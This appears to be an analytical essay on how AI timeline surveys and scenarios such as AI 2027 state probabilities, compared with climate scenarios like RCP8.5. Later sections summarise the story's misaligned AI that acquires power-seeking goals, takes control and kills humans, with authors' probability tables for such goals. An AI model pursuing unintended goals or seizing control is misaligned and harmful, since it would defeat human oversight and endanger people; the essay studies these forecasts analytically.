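Surveys add further steps between what a person believes and the published number. The best-known survey of AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered that October. Its most quoted result is a median of 2047 for *high-level machine intelligence*, the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The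 median in the 2022 survey was 2060, according to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

The median moved 13 years in one year, so the 2023 figures are best treated as historical. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods promised the 2024 results "soon". Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is more recent but covers a different panel, surveyed in April and May 2026.

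"Experts expect it in 2047" doesn't separate each expert's own uncertainty from the disagreement among experts. Suppose everyone in one group gives an event a 50% chance, while in another group half say 0% and half say 100%. The average is 50% in both groups, but half of the second group is certain of something false, and it would be worth finding out why its members disagree.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 survey answers. The median probability that full automation would be feasible by 2048 was 20%, but the middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1% to 60%. For 2103, the median was 80% and the middle half ranged from 25% to 100%. When asked about the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100, many experts gave a probability near zero and many others gave one near 100%, so few experts gave an answer close to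 the average.

The median expert is also a composite, since the respondent in the middle for 2048 may be far from the middle for 2103. Nobody answered a question about either year. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the analysts fitted a curve to those three points. Earlier analyses used a type of curve that can't always pass through all three. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

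The analysts then have to combine the curves. Averaging the years doesn't work, because a few people give enormous numbers. When respondents were asked how long it would be until there was a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation, the mean answer was about 784,000 years and the median was 70. Averaging the probabilities works better, but the result barely reflects the difference between unlikely and extremely unlikely. The average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and the average of 0.1% and 10% is 5.05%.

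Another method, the geometric mean of the odds, gives 3.2% for the first pair and 1.0% for the second. It doesn't work for this survey because a single probability of zero makes the combined result zero, and many of the fitted curves were practically at 0% or 100%. Adamczewski used the median but had "very low" confidence that it was better than the average.

His combined forecast gives 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The earlier analysis of high-level machine intelligence gave 20% by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. The same survey can therefore produce medians 26 years apart, depending on which questions the analyst includes and how they combine the answers.

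Adamczewski recommended three ways to word the result, depending on the space available. The longest explains what the experts forecast, gives the 20% and 80% dates, and states that the experts disagreed substantially, with the range of the middle half of their answers for each date. A shorter version is that surveyed experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably (80%) will be by 2103. The shortest is that full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103".

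He preferred any of these to a median year alone. The longest is the best choice if there is room, because only it shows the disagreement. The shortest omits the 20% chance of an earlier date, which matters a great deal to anyone preparing for early arrival.

### How the question changes the answer

Each timing question in the survey had two forms. Half the respondents gave the number of years until an event reached a given probability, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen within a given number of years. Some answered about machines doing every task and others about machines doing every occupation. These are the median answers from 2023, as Adamczewski reports them.

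| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

People who named a date put the 50% point for every task 20 years away, while those who named a probability gave only 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. Asking for the probability by a given year therefore produced a median 20 years later than asking for the year of a given probability. Adamczewski notes that the effect occurs throughout the survey. For the job of retail salesperson, the median probability given for 2043 was 50%, but about 85% of the respondents who gave dates put the 50% point in 2043 or earlier.

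The choice between tasks and occupations matters even more. The 50% point is 20 years away for every task and 70 years away for every occupation, even though machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Adamczewski found that people report the task-based result far more often.

Definitions also change as people repeat them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes high-level machine intelligence as able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That definition is much easier to meet than doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but the review gives the same median of 2047 for it.

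The form of the question doesn't always have such a clear effect. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive and feel things from its own point of view. Researchers who gave probabilities had a median of 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. Those who gave dates had medians of 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%, so they were more confident about 2100, as in the AI Impacts survey. But when Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, the medians from the two forms did not differ significantly.

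The date question was flawed because respondents couldn't answer "never". When Dreksler and colleagues asked separately, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI would never have subjective experience. Someone who believes that has no 90th percentile to report, but respondents had to give one, and the public's median answer was 2075. Dreksler and colleagues warned that the lack of a "never" option may have made the dates too early.

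A survey should use both forms and publish the results separately before combining them. Single forecasters can do the same by writing down their median year and later, without looking at their first answer, the probability they give to the event happening by that year. If the two answers don't match, the forecast isn't ready to publish.

### Before and after listening to other people

A forecaster's number can also include other people's opinions. In the *Q2.5* update, Kokotajlo estimated how quickly AI's contribution to coding speed was growing. He worked from surveys of Anthropic's employees, which suggested that it was doubling about every three and a half months, but he used five months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coders twice as fast at the time and that an automated coder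 would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. AI's contribution, measured as the speedup minus 1, therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which is about 4.2 doublings. That takes 21 months if each doubling takes five months and 15 months if each takes three and a half, so the slower rate delays the automated coder by about six months in this simple calculation.

Deferring to people who know more is often sensible, and someone making a decision should usually want the number that results. But it causes problems when readers combine forecasts. Suppose that, on their own evidence, Ana would give an event 20% and Ben would give it 60%. Ana respects Ben's judgement, so she moves halfway towards his view and publishes 40%, while Ben publishes 60%. A reader who averages the published numbers gets 50% instead of 40%, the average of their separate views, because Ben's opinion has counted one and a half times.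 If Ben also defers to Ana, their numbers may end up close together, and readers will mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

Forecasters should therefore say whether a number is from before or after they deferred, and give both if the difference is large. They should also be careful when one person's methods agree. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because three ways of estimating when the automated coder would arrive gave him basically the same answer. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, and the update acknowledged that the authors might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

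### How firm the probability is

Two people who both give a 50% chance can differ in how easily new information would change their estimate. Someone about to toss a fair coin will learn nothing useful before it lands, but someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 50% chance might say 30% or 70% after an afternoon's reading. One commenter on Kokotajlo and colleagues' *Q1 2026* update first placed their own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After looking at the numbers more closely, they wrote that they were close to Lifland on the two main milestones and admitted that their views "aren't that stable on reflection".

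Many forecasters give a range of probabilities, such as 10–50%. Without an explanation, readers can't tell whether the range reflects several authors' views, the results of several models, or one person's reluctance to choose a number. They also can't tell which number to use in a decision.

Gregory Lewis argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that forecasters should give their best single number and report its *resilience*, meaning how far they would expect it to move with more evidence or thought. Readers can then see that the number isn't firm without losing the information that a vague number would leave out.

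A forecaster who reports resilience also has to keep the numbers consistent, because today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 30% chance, and a test next year could change that estimate. If there is a 25% chance that the result will raise the probability to 60%, the other result has to lower it to 20%, since 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%. A forecaster who expects the evidence to raise the probability on average should raise it now.

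Lewis's approach is the better default, though there are reasons to give a range. A commenter on the *Response* suggested that people who refuse to base life decisions on a model's probabilities may want to consider several probability distributions and choose the plan that does best under the least favourable one. For them, a range is the set of probabilities they can't rule out. A single figure such as 37% also looks more scientific than it is, which was titotal's complaint about the model's dates. But a cautious reader can still plan with a central number and a statement of how far it might move, while a bare range gives other readers no central number.

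The direction of the evidence can matter as well. A reader asked AI Futures Project whether a year of new data should make its forecast less uncertain. The reply was that it should on average, "or else we're messing something up", but that the uncertainty could also grow. If progress looked as fast as expected or faster, the forecasters would probably become a little more confident. If it looked slower, the probability would spread over more years and they might become less confident. A statement like this is more useful if it names the evidence and the size of the change:

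> We give a 30% chance that an automated coder arrives by the end of 2028. We would raise this to about 60% if coding speed at the leading companies doubles again by next June, and lower it to about 20% if it doesn't.

### A checklist

Before publishing a number, a forecaster can check that the sentence or caption around it covers five things:

- Author: the person or group whose view it is, how many people a group's number represents, and whether they had deferred to others.
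- Milestone: the definition the forecaster used, including whether AI has to reach it inside a company or in public. Lifland and Jurkovic meant inside the company.
- Method: model output, final judgement or survey, with the form of the question if it was a survey.
- Condition: what the forecast assumes, such as no deliberate slowdown.
- Date: when the forecaster last revised that particular number. In May 2025 Lifland updated his own model results, so the table then showed them beside Jurkovic's from April.

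## Working out how probable a detailed story is

The probability that *AI 2027* comes true in every detail is close to zero, even though it is its authors' "best guess". The same would be true of any story of that length, however good its author.

Suppose a story makes ten claims and its author gives each an 80% chance. If the claims are independent, meaning that the truth of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all ten are true is 0.8^10, or about 11%. For the whole story to have a 50% chance, each claim would need a chance of about 93%. In psychology experiments, people often judge a story more likely when it has more detail, but adding a claim can never raise the probability of the whole story.

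The same author can expect about eight of the ten claims to come true, and there is an 88% chance that at least seven will. Most readers probably care more about these figures than about the 11% chance that all ten come true.

### Claims that share a cause

The claims in a story about AI are rarely independent. The probability of the whole story is the chance of the first claim, multiplied by the chance of the second if the first is true, then by the chance of the third if the first two are true, and so on.

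Lifland gave an example of such a link on AXRP. He expects the time until automated coding and the time from there to superintelligence to be either both short or both long, because both depend on how much ability developers get from a given amount of computing power and research. If AI automated coding within a year, the remaining progress would probably also take less computing power and research. Lifland and Jurkovic put a similar link into their benchmarks-and-gaps model, which draws most of the gap sizes with a positive correlation.

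Suppose there is a 75% chance that AI research turns out to be easy to speed up. If it does, each of the ten claims has a 95% chance of being true, and if it doesn't, each has a 35% chance. Each claim still has an 80% chance overall, but the probability of the whole story changes a lot.

| Ten claims at 80% each | Independent | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| All ten true | 11% | 45% |
| Average number true | 8 | 8 |
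| Five or fewer true | 3% | 23% |

When its claims share a cause, the story is four times as likely to be right on all of them and about seven times as likely to be wrong on at least half.

In this example, the first claim has an 80% chance of being true, the second has an 88% chance if the first is true, and the third has a 92% chance if the first two are. Later claims approach 95%, because each claim that comes true is further evidence that the research is easy. Multiplying all ten probabilities gives 45%. An author who has spent months working on a story may feel that every claim has a 95% chance given the earlier ones, which multiplies to 60%. That is too high because it leaves out the 25% chance that the research isn't easy.

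A detailed story can't be more probable than its least likely claim, however strongly its claims are linked. Lifland gives the AI's specific goals a 10% or 20% chance, so by his estimate *AI 2027* as a whole is at most 20% likely.

### Why the literal figure is uninformative

The story by Kokotajlo and colleagues includes many small details, such as the stock market rising 30% in 2026, 10,000 people protesting against AI in Washington, and China building a huge data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. If a story made 100 independent claims like these, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be about one in 38,000. With only 20 independent claims at 80% each, it would be about one in 87. Each claim in the shorter story is twice as likely to be false, but the whole story is more than 400 times as likely to be entirely true because it makes fewer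 claims.

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, was published in August 2021 and covered the years 2022 to 2026. In it, AI first plays the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten that this happened in late 2022. The story as a whole was therefore false with four years still to run, yet Alexander thought it was a remarkably good forecast for one written before ChatGPT. He was judging how much of it came true, which is a more sensible test than whether every detail did.

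### The most plausible story at a given level of detail

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo aimed to write a history of the future for which he knew no alternative that was "similarly detailed and clearly more plausible to me". This standard compares the story only with others of similar detail, so an author gains nothing by being vague. A story can meet it even if any number of others are about equally plausible, or if there are better ones that the author hasn't thought of. Kokotajlo admitted that his story seemed implausible in several places, but he couldn't think of anything better, so he moved on. He expected the real world to depart from his story quickly.

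His method followed the multiplication rule above. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it was true, wrote a history of 2023 on that basis, and continued year by year.

Kokotajlo also said that anyone who wanted to use the story's errors against his judgement should produce their own story from 2021, equally detailed and more accurate. This condition is too strict, although it is fair to someone who took the risk of being specific. Alexander lists a rise in AI-generated propaganda among Kokotajlo's failed predictions. A critic who had doubted that one prediction in 2021 would have been right about it without writing a story that covered five years.

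A story can also be the most plausible one of its kind because hardly anybody else has tried to write one. Kokotajlo and colleagues planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives to *AI 2027*, but Lifland told AXRP that the scenarios people submitted were less exciting than the authors had hoped.

Lifland described the aim of *AI 2027* similarly. He accepted that a vague text is more likely to be true, but thought a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to work with, even if each is unlikely. He added that the authors had never worked out exactly what they were optimising for.

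### Thirty-three quiet months

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, and its main plot runs for 33 months, to December 2027. If each month has Lifland's 3% chance of something extraordinary, an author writing month by month would make every month quiet. The chance of 33 quiet months in a row is 0.97³³, or 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one extraordinary event.

| Extraordinary events in 33 months | Probability |
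|---|---|
| None | 36.6% |
| One | 37.4% |
| Two or more | 26.0% |

The most likely number of events is one, by a small margin, but a story with a single event in a particular month, such as May 2026, has a probability of only 1.1%. A story with no events is more likely than any one of the 33 single-event stories, and slightly less likely than all 33 combined. An author who asks "what happens this month?" 33 times will write a different story from one who first asks how many events to expect.

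A reader in an online discussion of *AI 2027* compared this to an image in which each dot has a 51% chance of being black and a 49% chance of being white. The single most likely image is completely black. But if the image has 10,000 dots, it will almost always have between 4,700 and 5,100 white ones. The reader advised choosing a summary that matters, such as the number of breakthroughs by a given date, and finding its most likely value.

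*AI 2027* partly follows this advice. Shortly before the superhuman coder arrives, the story includes two technical breakthroughs, one that lets AI reason in long strings of numbers instead of written words and another that gives its copies a shared memory. Either would be unlikely in any particular month, so an author writing month by month might never include them. One author explained that they thought some breakthroughs would probably come before the superhuman coder, so they picked the most likely candidates.

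*AI 2027* treats the AI's goals in the same way. Suppose there is a 40% chance that an AI has the goals its makers intended, and a 60% chance that it has one of six other goals, at 10% each. The intended goals are the most likely of the seven outcomes, but the AI is more likely to have an unintended goal than the intended ones. *AI 2027* chooses between intended and unintended goals first, and then picks a specific unintended goal.

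Starting with the broad questions is sensible, but it leaves the author free to choose how to group the outcomes. An author can make almost any outcome "the most likely" by splitting some outcomes and lumping others together, and can guard against this by saying which categories they compared.

### Adding surprises on purpose

An author can also draw surprises at random, by listing the kinds of shock that could happen, giving each a monthly probability, and using a random number generator to pick which ones occur and when. This prevents the author from choosing the shock that best suits the plot, but a single draw can be unrepresentative. If the chance of a shock is 3% a month, 37% of draws over 33 months contain no shock and 8% contain three or more. For a single story, it is probably better to include exactly one shock and draw only its kind and month at random.

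The shock also has to fit the forecast's conditions. Lifland and Jurkovic's conditions exclude catastrophes and serious supply chain disruption, so an earthquake that shuts Taiwan's chip factories would put the story outside the forecast. An author who keeps those conditions needs a different kind of surprise, such as an unexpected discovery or a political scandal. The conditions also make a quiet story easier to defend, because they remove part of the 3%.

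The cost is to the author's credibility. Suppose the 3% consists of ten equally likely kinds of shock. Any one kind, in any one month, has a probability of 0.3%, and a critic can correctly call it a one-in-300 event. A note beside the event would at least give the fair figure:

> We think there is about a 63% chance of at least one shock this large by the end of 2027. We drew the kind of shock and the month at random, and this particular combination is very unlikely.

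A note may not be enough for a hostile reader, and too many notes have drawbacks. One reader wished the authors had warned more visibly that events would probably run slower than the story. One of the authors agreed that they perhaps should have, but he thought it might have been hard to do without losing the trust of readers who are used to fewer caveats.

### Whether step-by-step stories run too fast

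Several readers objected that choosing the most likely next step each time produces a story that runs too fast. This happens partly because a stage can overrun by more than it can finish early, as in the earlier three-stage example. Leaving out surprises also makes the story too fast, because a lucky discovery can save only the time that remains, while a strict law or a war can add many years.

Choosing the most likely step each time may not produce the most likely story. Suppose a company has a 60% chance of keeping a powerful new model secret, in which case three government responses are equally likely. It has a 40% chance of releasing the model, in which case the government has a 90% chance of intervening. An author who chooses the most likely step each time has the company keep the model secret and ends up with a story that has a 20% chance of happening, while release followed by government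 intervention has a 36% chance.

One author replied that they had used "mode" only for the most likely year for the superhuman coder to arrive. For the rest of the plot, the author said, they had chosen what seemed most likely at each point while keeping the whole course of events plausible. Kokotajlo and colleagues also wrote the story through to an ending, scrapped it and started again, which gave them a chance to notice if the story as a whole was implausible.

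This is a good answer for the arrival date, which did not come from adding up steps. It is less convincing for the months that follow. In the story, superintelligence comes nine months after the superhuman coder, while the median in Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast is 13 months. Kokotajlo and colleagues called the pace of 2027 "roughly our median guess" and thought progress could plausibly be up to about five times faster or slower. At those extremes, the events of 2027 would take ten weeks or five years, so they could finish just under ten months early or four years late.

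In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimated that AI was progressing at roughly 70–90% of the story's pace. This fits the objection, but the gap is modest, and a single outcome can't show whether the method was biased or the authors were a little unlucky. The story's details were less accurate than its pace. In its mid-2026 chapter, the Chinese government begins to merge its companies' AI research, which the update concluded had apparently not happened.

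### Why the story takes place in 2027

The date came from Kokotajlo, whose median for AGI fell to 2027 when he joined OpenAI in late 2022 and was still 2027 when work on the first draft began, according to AI Futures Project's dated record. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that companies had not yet trained it much on those. Kokotajlo also knew of no benchmark on which the trend had AI reaching the top score later than 2027.

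| Date | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft begins | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |

Kokotajlo, the project's lead author, moved his forecast to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. His main reason was Lifland and Jurkovic's benchmarks-and-gaps argument, which was part of the project's own research. The story's date was now earlier than his forecast. The team considered moving the story back a year but decided against it because the rewrite would have taken a long time and would not have changed the story's implications, and because Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the most likely year. He later said that they would have rewritten the story if they had concluded from the timelines model that 2027 was implausible.

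Lifland's median was four years later than the year in the title, but the group wanted the story to represent Kokotajlo's view because they thought giving one person the final say was better than deciding by committee. Lifland later said it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between the two. He had also given some weight to warning people that things could move very soon, but wasn't sure whether this had affected the decision.

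The plot also lagged behind the authors' views. Lifland told AXRP that when they began, one company seemed to be clearly ahead, so they wrote the story that way. By publication the race looked closer, but they kept the single leader because changing it would have affected the whole story. A long scenario can easily be a year behind its authors' beliefs when it is published. Authors can address this by stating when they settled the main assumptions and which ones they would now change.

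Kokotajlo and colleagues did some of this in a footnote. In November 2025 they added a paragraph to the introduction explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians had been somewhat later.

### Testing the percentile rule

Lifland defended the choice of 2027 with the rule that an openly stated mode is fine between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles. His and Jurkovic's published forecasts allow a rough test. In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The table gives only years for the forecasts, so the chances below are estimated from lognormal curves that start in April 2025 and pass through the middle of each of the two stated years. The last column shows how far each estimate moves if the dates fall earlier or later in those years.

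| Final forecast, April 2025 | 10th percentile | Median | Chance by end of March 2027 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 2026 | 2028 | 26% | 15–38% |
| Lifland | 2026 | 2030 | 19% | 13–28% |
| FutureSearch | 2027 | 2033 | 8% | 5–12% |

The story's date passes under Jurkovic's forecast and probably under Lifland's, since Lifland's 19% is very close to Alexander's description of an "80th percentile fast scenario". It fails under FutureSearch's forecast, but FutureSearch's forecasters did not write the story. Kokotajlo's forecast is not in the table, but his AGI median is 2028, so the date would almost certainly pass under his forecast too.

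The story's date for superintelligence is less likely to be met than its date for the coder. On these figures, Lifland gave the coder about a 19% chance of arriving on time. If it did, the takeoff forecast puts the chance of superintelligence by December 2027 at slightly less than 50%, so the chance of both is about 9%. Superintelligence could also arrive by then if the coder came late and progress afterward was faster. That adds a few percentage points, but the story's date is still near or below Lifland's 15th percentile. An author who uses the rule should apply it to the last important date as well as the first.

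The rule is also very permissive. On the same curve, Lifland's 15th percentile is in late 2026 and his 85th is in early 2042, so he could have set the coder's arrival almost anywhere in a 15-year span if he ignored the requirement that the date be his most likely one. A story set at the early end would have an 85% chance of being too early. The percentiles exclude only dates that the author considers very unlikely, so most of the protection for readers comes from the condition that authors be open. The simplest way to meet that condition is to print the probability next to the story's date.

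### Probabilities for the claims that carry the story

It helps to give probabilities for the few claims that the rest of the plot depends on. To find them, the author can reverse each claim in the story and see how much else has to change. If only 1,000 people join the protest in Washington, nothing else changes, but if the AI has the goals its makers intended, the "race" ending no longer makes sense. Lifland lists timing, misalignment and government involvement as the points on which the authors tried to give their most likely view, and that list is a good start.

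Each of these probabilities should be conditional on the earlier events in the plot. Suppose an author gives the superhuman coder a 20% chance of arriving by the story's date. If it does, they give a 60% chance that its successors have goals their makers didn't intend, and if that happens too, a 70% chance that the government becomes deeply involved. The core of the story then has a probability of about 8%. If the author thinks the last two probabilities don't depend on when the coder arrives, the core without its date has a 42% chance, given that the coder arrives at some point. A reader who is worried about misalignment should look at the 42%, because a later arrival would do little to reassure them.

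The best example of such numbers in *AI 2027* is in *AI Goals Forecast*, a supplement on the AI's possible goals. Kokotajlo (2025) sorted these goals into broad kinds. Three of the authors then estimated the chance that each kind would feature prominently in a true account of the goals of Agent-3, a fictional AI system in the story.

| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
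| The company's written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Being rewarded in training | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies, or goals useful for almost anything | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Here, a proxy is a goal that was correlated with reward during training but was not the reward itself. Some goals, such as knowledge, power and resources, are useful for almost anything, and Agent-4, a later system in the story, ends up with goals like these.

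Each column adds up to 250% or 260% because an AI can have several kinds of goal at once. Each author therefore expected about two and a half of the six kinds to feature prominently. The table also shows disagreements that the story has to leave out. For example, Kokotajlo gave reward a 50% chance and Larsen gave it 5%.

The authors gave proxies and generally useful goals probabilities of 50%, 80% and 50%. These figures are easy to mistake for the probability of the specific version in the story, for which Lifland recalled only 10% or 20%. The higher figures are for a broad category of goals that may be one influence among several, whereas in the story the AI adopts such goals as its main purpose.

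The table also leaves out the chance that the AI is misaligned, the number the plot most depends on. Lifland gave the written specification a 40% chance of featuring prominently in the AI's goals, and gave the developers' intentions the same chance. Because the two can overlap, the chance that at least one features prominently could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, and even then the AI might have other goals that conflict with it. Lifland told AXRP that the authors had no forecast for alignment comparable to the one for takeoff. They made the AI in the story misaligned mostly because that was the team's median view when they began, and he said he was generally confused about the chance that alignment would go well. If they believed the chance of misalignment was about 60%, reporting that figure with a note that no model supported it would have been more useful than leaving it out.

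Lifland's interview contains enough to label several other parts of the story.

| Part of *AI 2027* | Lifland's view in 2026 | Suitable label |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI that takes control kills all humans | Below 50%; many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote it | Probability |
| One company is far ahead of its rivals | A close race is more likely | Illustration, out of date |
| The company tries particular safety techniques at particular times | Plausible examples, with no confidence in any of them | Illustration |
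| The AI waits until 2030 to act against humans | No strong view on the timing | Illustration |

The first row matters most, because many readers will remember the deaths better than anything else in the story. When they reach the deaths, they should be able to see that the story's authors thought a misaligned AI in full control was about as likely to leave some people alive as to kill everyone.

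Kokotajlo and colleagues put some warnings inside the story. In a box at the end of 2026, they explain that the forecast up to then rests largely on extending existing trends and that what follows is much less certain. In another, in October 2027, they compare their task to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. If each box also gave a probability for the next major event in the story, readers could see how much less certain the authors had become.

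## Deciding whether to give each scenario a probability

An author who publishes several scenarios has to decide whether to say how likely each one is. Climate researchers have argued about this since 2001, long enough to see how readers use scenarios published without probabilities.

### The argument over climate scenarios

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published a set of scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions without saying which was more likely. The scenarios "are not assigned probabilities of occurrence" (quoted in IPCC, 2007).

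In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, published in *Nature*, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider (2001) objected that anyone who wants to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. Two months later, in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) replied that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur". Nakicenovic had led the work on the IPCC's scenarios.

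The IPCC later summarised both sides' reasoning. Schneider and his allies thought that if experts didn't supply probabilities, decision-makers would supply their own, without the techniques experts use to control well-known biases. Their opponents said climate change involves *deep uncertainty*, meaning that people don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works and what numbers to put into a model of it, so an expert's probability may misrepresent how little anyone knows.

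Each side is right about some uses of scenarios. Suppose a city is choosing a sea wall and has four scenarios for the sea level. If one affordable design holds in all four, the city can build it without knowing which scenario is most likely. But suppose protection against the highest scenario costs an extra $50 million and would prevent $500 million of damage if that scenario occurred. On average, the extra height pays for itself if the scenario has more than a 10% chance, and the city can't judge that from the list of scenarios alone. Even a rough expert estimate of 15% to 40% would be enough to decide, because the whole range is above 10%. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios*, a study of greenhouse gas (GHG) scenarios, likewise argues that climate risk analysis requires probabilities.

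Schneider's side was right that people would supply their own probabilities. In 2001 the climate scientists Wigley and Raper estimated the probability of different amounts of warming by treating all the IPCC's scenarios as equally likely, which the IPCC called the most controversial assumption in their work. Equal weighting makes the probabilities depend on how many scenarios of each kind the scenario authors wrote. If one scenario in four has high emissions, high emissions get 25%. If the authors split that scenario into two variants, high emissions get 40% without any new evidence. In *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, Ho, Budescu and Bosetti (2019) asked experts to judge the scenarios and concluded that some were more likely than others.

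### How RCP8.5 became the expected future

RCP8.5 is a climate scenario with very high emissions, named for the extra heating it reaches in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. In a 2025 report quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Trump administration argued that RCP8.5 was meant as a low-probability case but that academic papers and the media widely came to call it "business-as-usual". The administration had a political interest in saying so, but some climate scientists made the same complaint. Readers naturally take "business as usual" to mean what will happen if nobody changes course, so they could mistake a study of the damage under RCP8.5 for a forecast.

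Opponents of climate policy also used the scenario. In 2018 the White House dismissed a climate report by 13 federal agencies and outside experts, partly because it included what the press secretary called "the most extreme version". In May 2025 an executive order listed RCP8.5 among its examples of how the previous government had used science misleadingly (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026, *Factcheck*).

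In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (April 2026), Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues set out seven new scenarios for the next round of climate modelling. They judged that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, had become "implausible" because of renewable energy cost trends, new climate policies and recent emissions. In *On the death of RCP8.5* (2026), Hausfather, Peters and Forster called this the scenario's "formal retirement".

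On 16 May President Trump posted that the UN's top climate committee, the IPCC, had just admitted its projections were wrong. The IPCC had not said this, and it doesn't develop scenarios such as RCP8.5. *The Australian* wrongly treated RCP8.5 as a forecast when it reported that scientists had "quietly scrapped the apocalyptic forecasts".

Van Vuuren and colleagues still give no probabilities. They accept that recent attempts to calculate them can be valuable, but object that these depend on methods and subjective judgements that few in the field share. They require only that each scenario be plausible, which they define as having a "non-negligible likelihood". They also expect the scenarios at the edges of the range to be less likely than those in the middle, because they designed one to be as high as plausible and another to be as low as plausible. Giving all seven scenarios equal weight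 would therefore contradict their expectations.

Other researchers have published probabilities. In *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*, Sarofim, Smith and colleagues combined a probabilistic database of future emissions with a simplified climate model. Their median radiative forcing for 2100 is 5.1 watts per square metre, with a 90% interval from 3.3 to 7.1. They put the chance of exceeding 8.5 at roughly 0.5% and the chance of staying below 2.6 at 1%.

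Keeping warming under 2°C would require staying below roughly 2.6, and three of the seven new scenarios describe futures of about that kind. Probability alone clearly didn't decide which scenarios were included. Governments have agreed to aim for low warming, so they want to know what it would involve even if they are unlikely to achieve it. Whether a 0.5% chance is negligible also depends on how bad the outcome would be, and readers can weigh the chance against the damage more easily when they are given the number than when they are told the outcome is "implausible".

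Lowering the highest emissions scenario does not rule out extreme warming either. According to *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from IAMC, a consortium of emissions modellers, warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 because of uncertainties in the climate system. Anyone who gives a climate scenario a probability should therefore say whether it applies to the emissions or to the resulting warming.

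It is hard to say whether a published probability would have prevented the misreadings. People can ignore a number as easily as a caveat, and Trump might have posted much the same thing anyway. But if RCP8.5 had been given a probability of, say, 5%, calling it business as usual would have been harder. Lowering that figure to 0.5% years later would have been an ordinary revision.

### The probability of extinction from AI

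In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against using probabilities of human extinction from AI in public policy. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic activity or as a help to companies. But they think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a reason, and that a probability is a reason only if it has a basis.

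They consider three possible bases for a probability. One is past cases, such as an insurer's records of accidents among similar drivers, but nothing like extinction from AI has happened before. Another is a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable model of how AI and its regulation will develop. The third is the forecaster's own judgement, but forecasters disagree widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

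Wording can affect answers even more than expertise does. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) cites a 2023 survey by the same institute about human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" with examples of other unlikely events beside the question.

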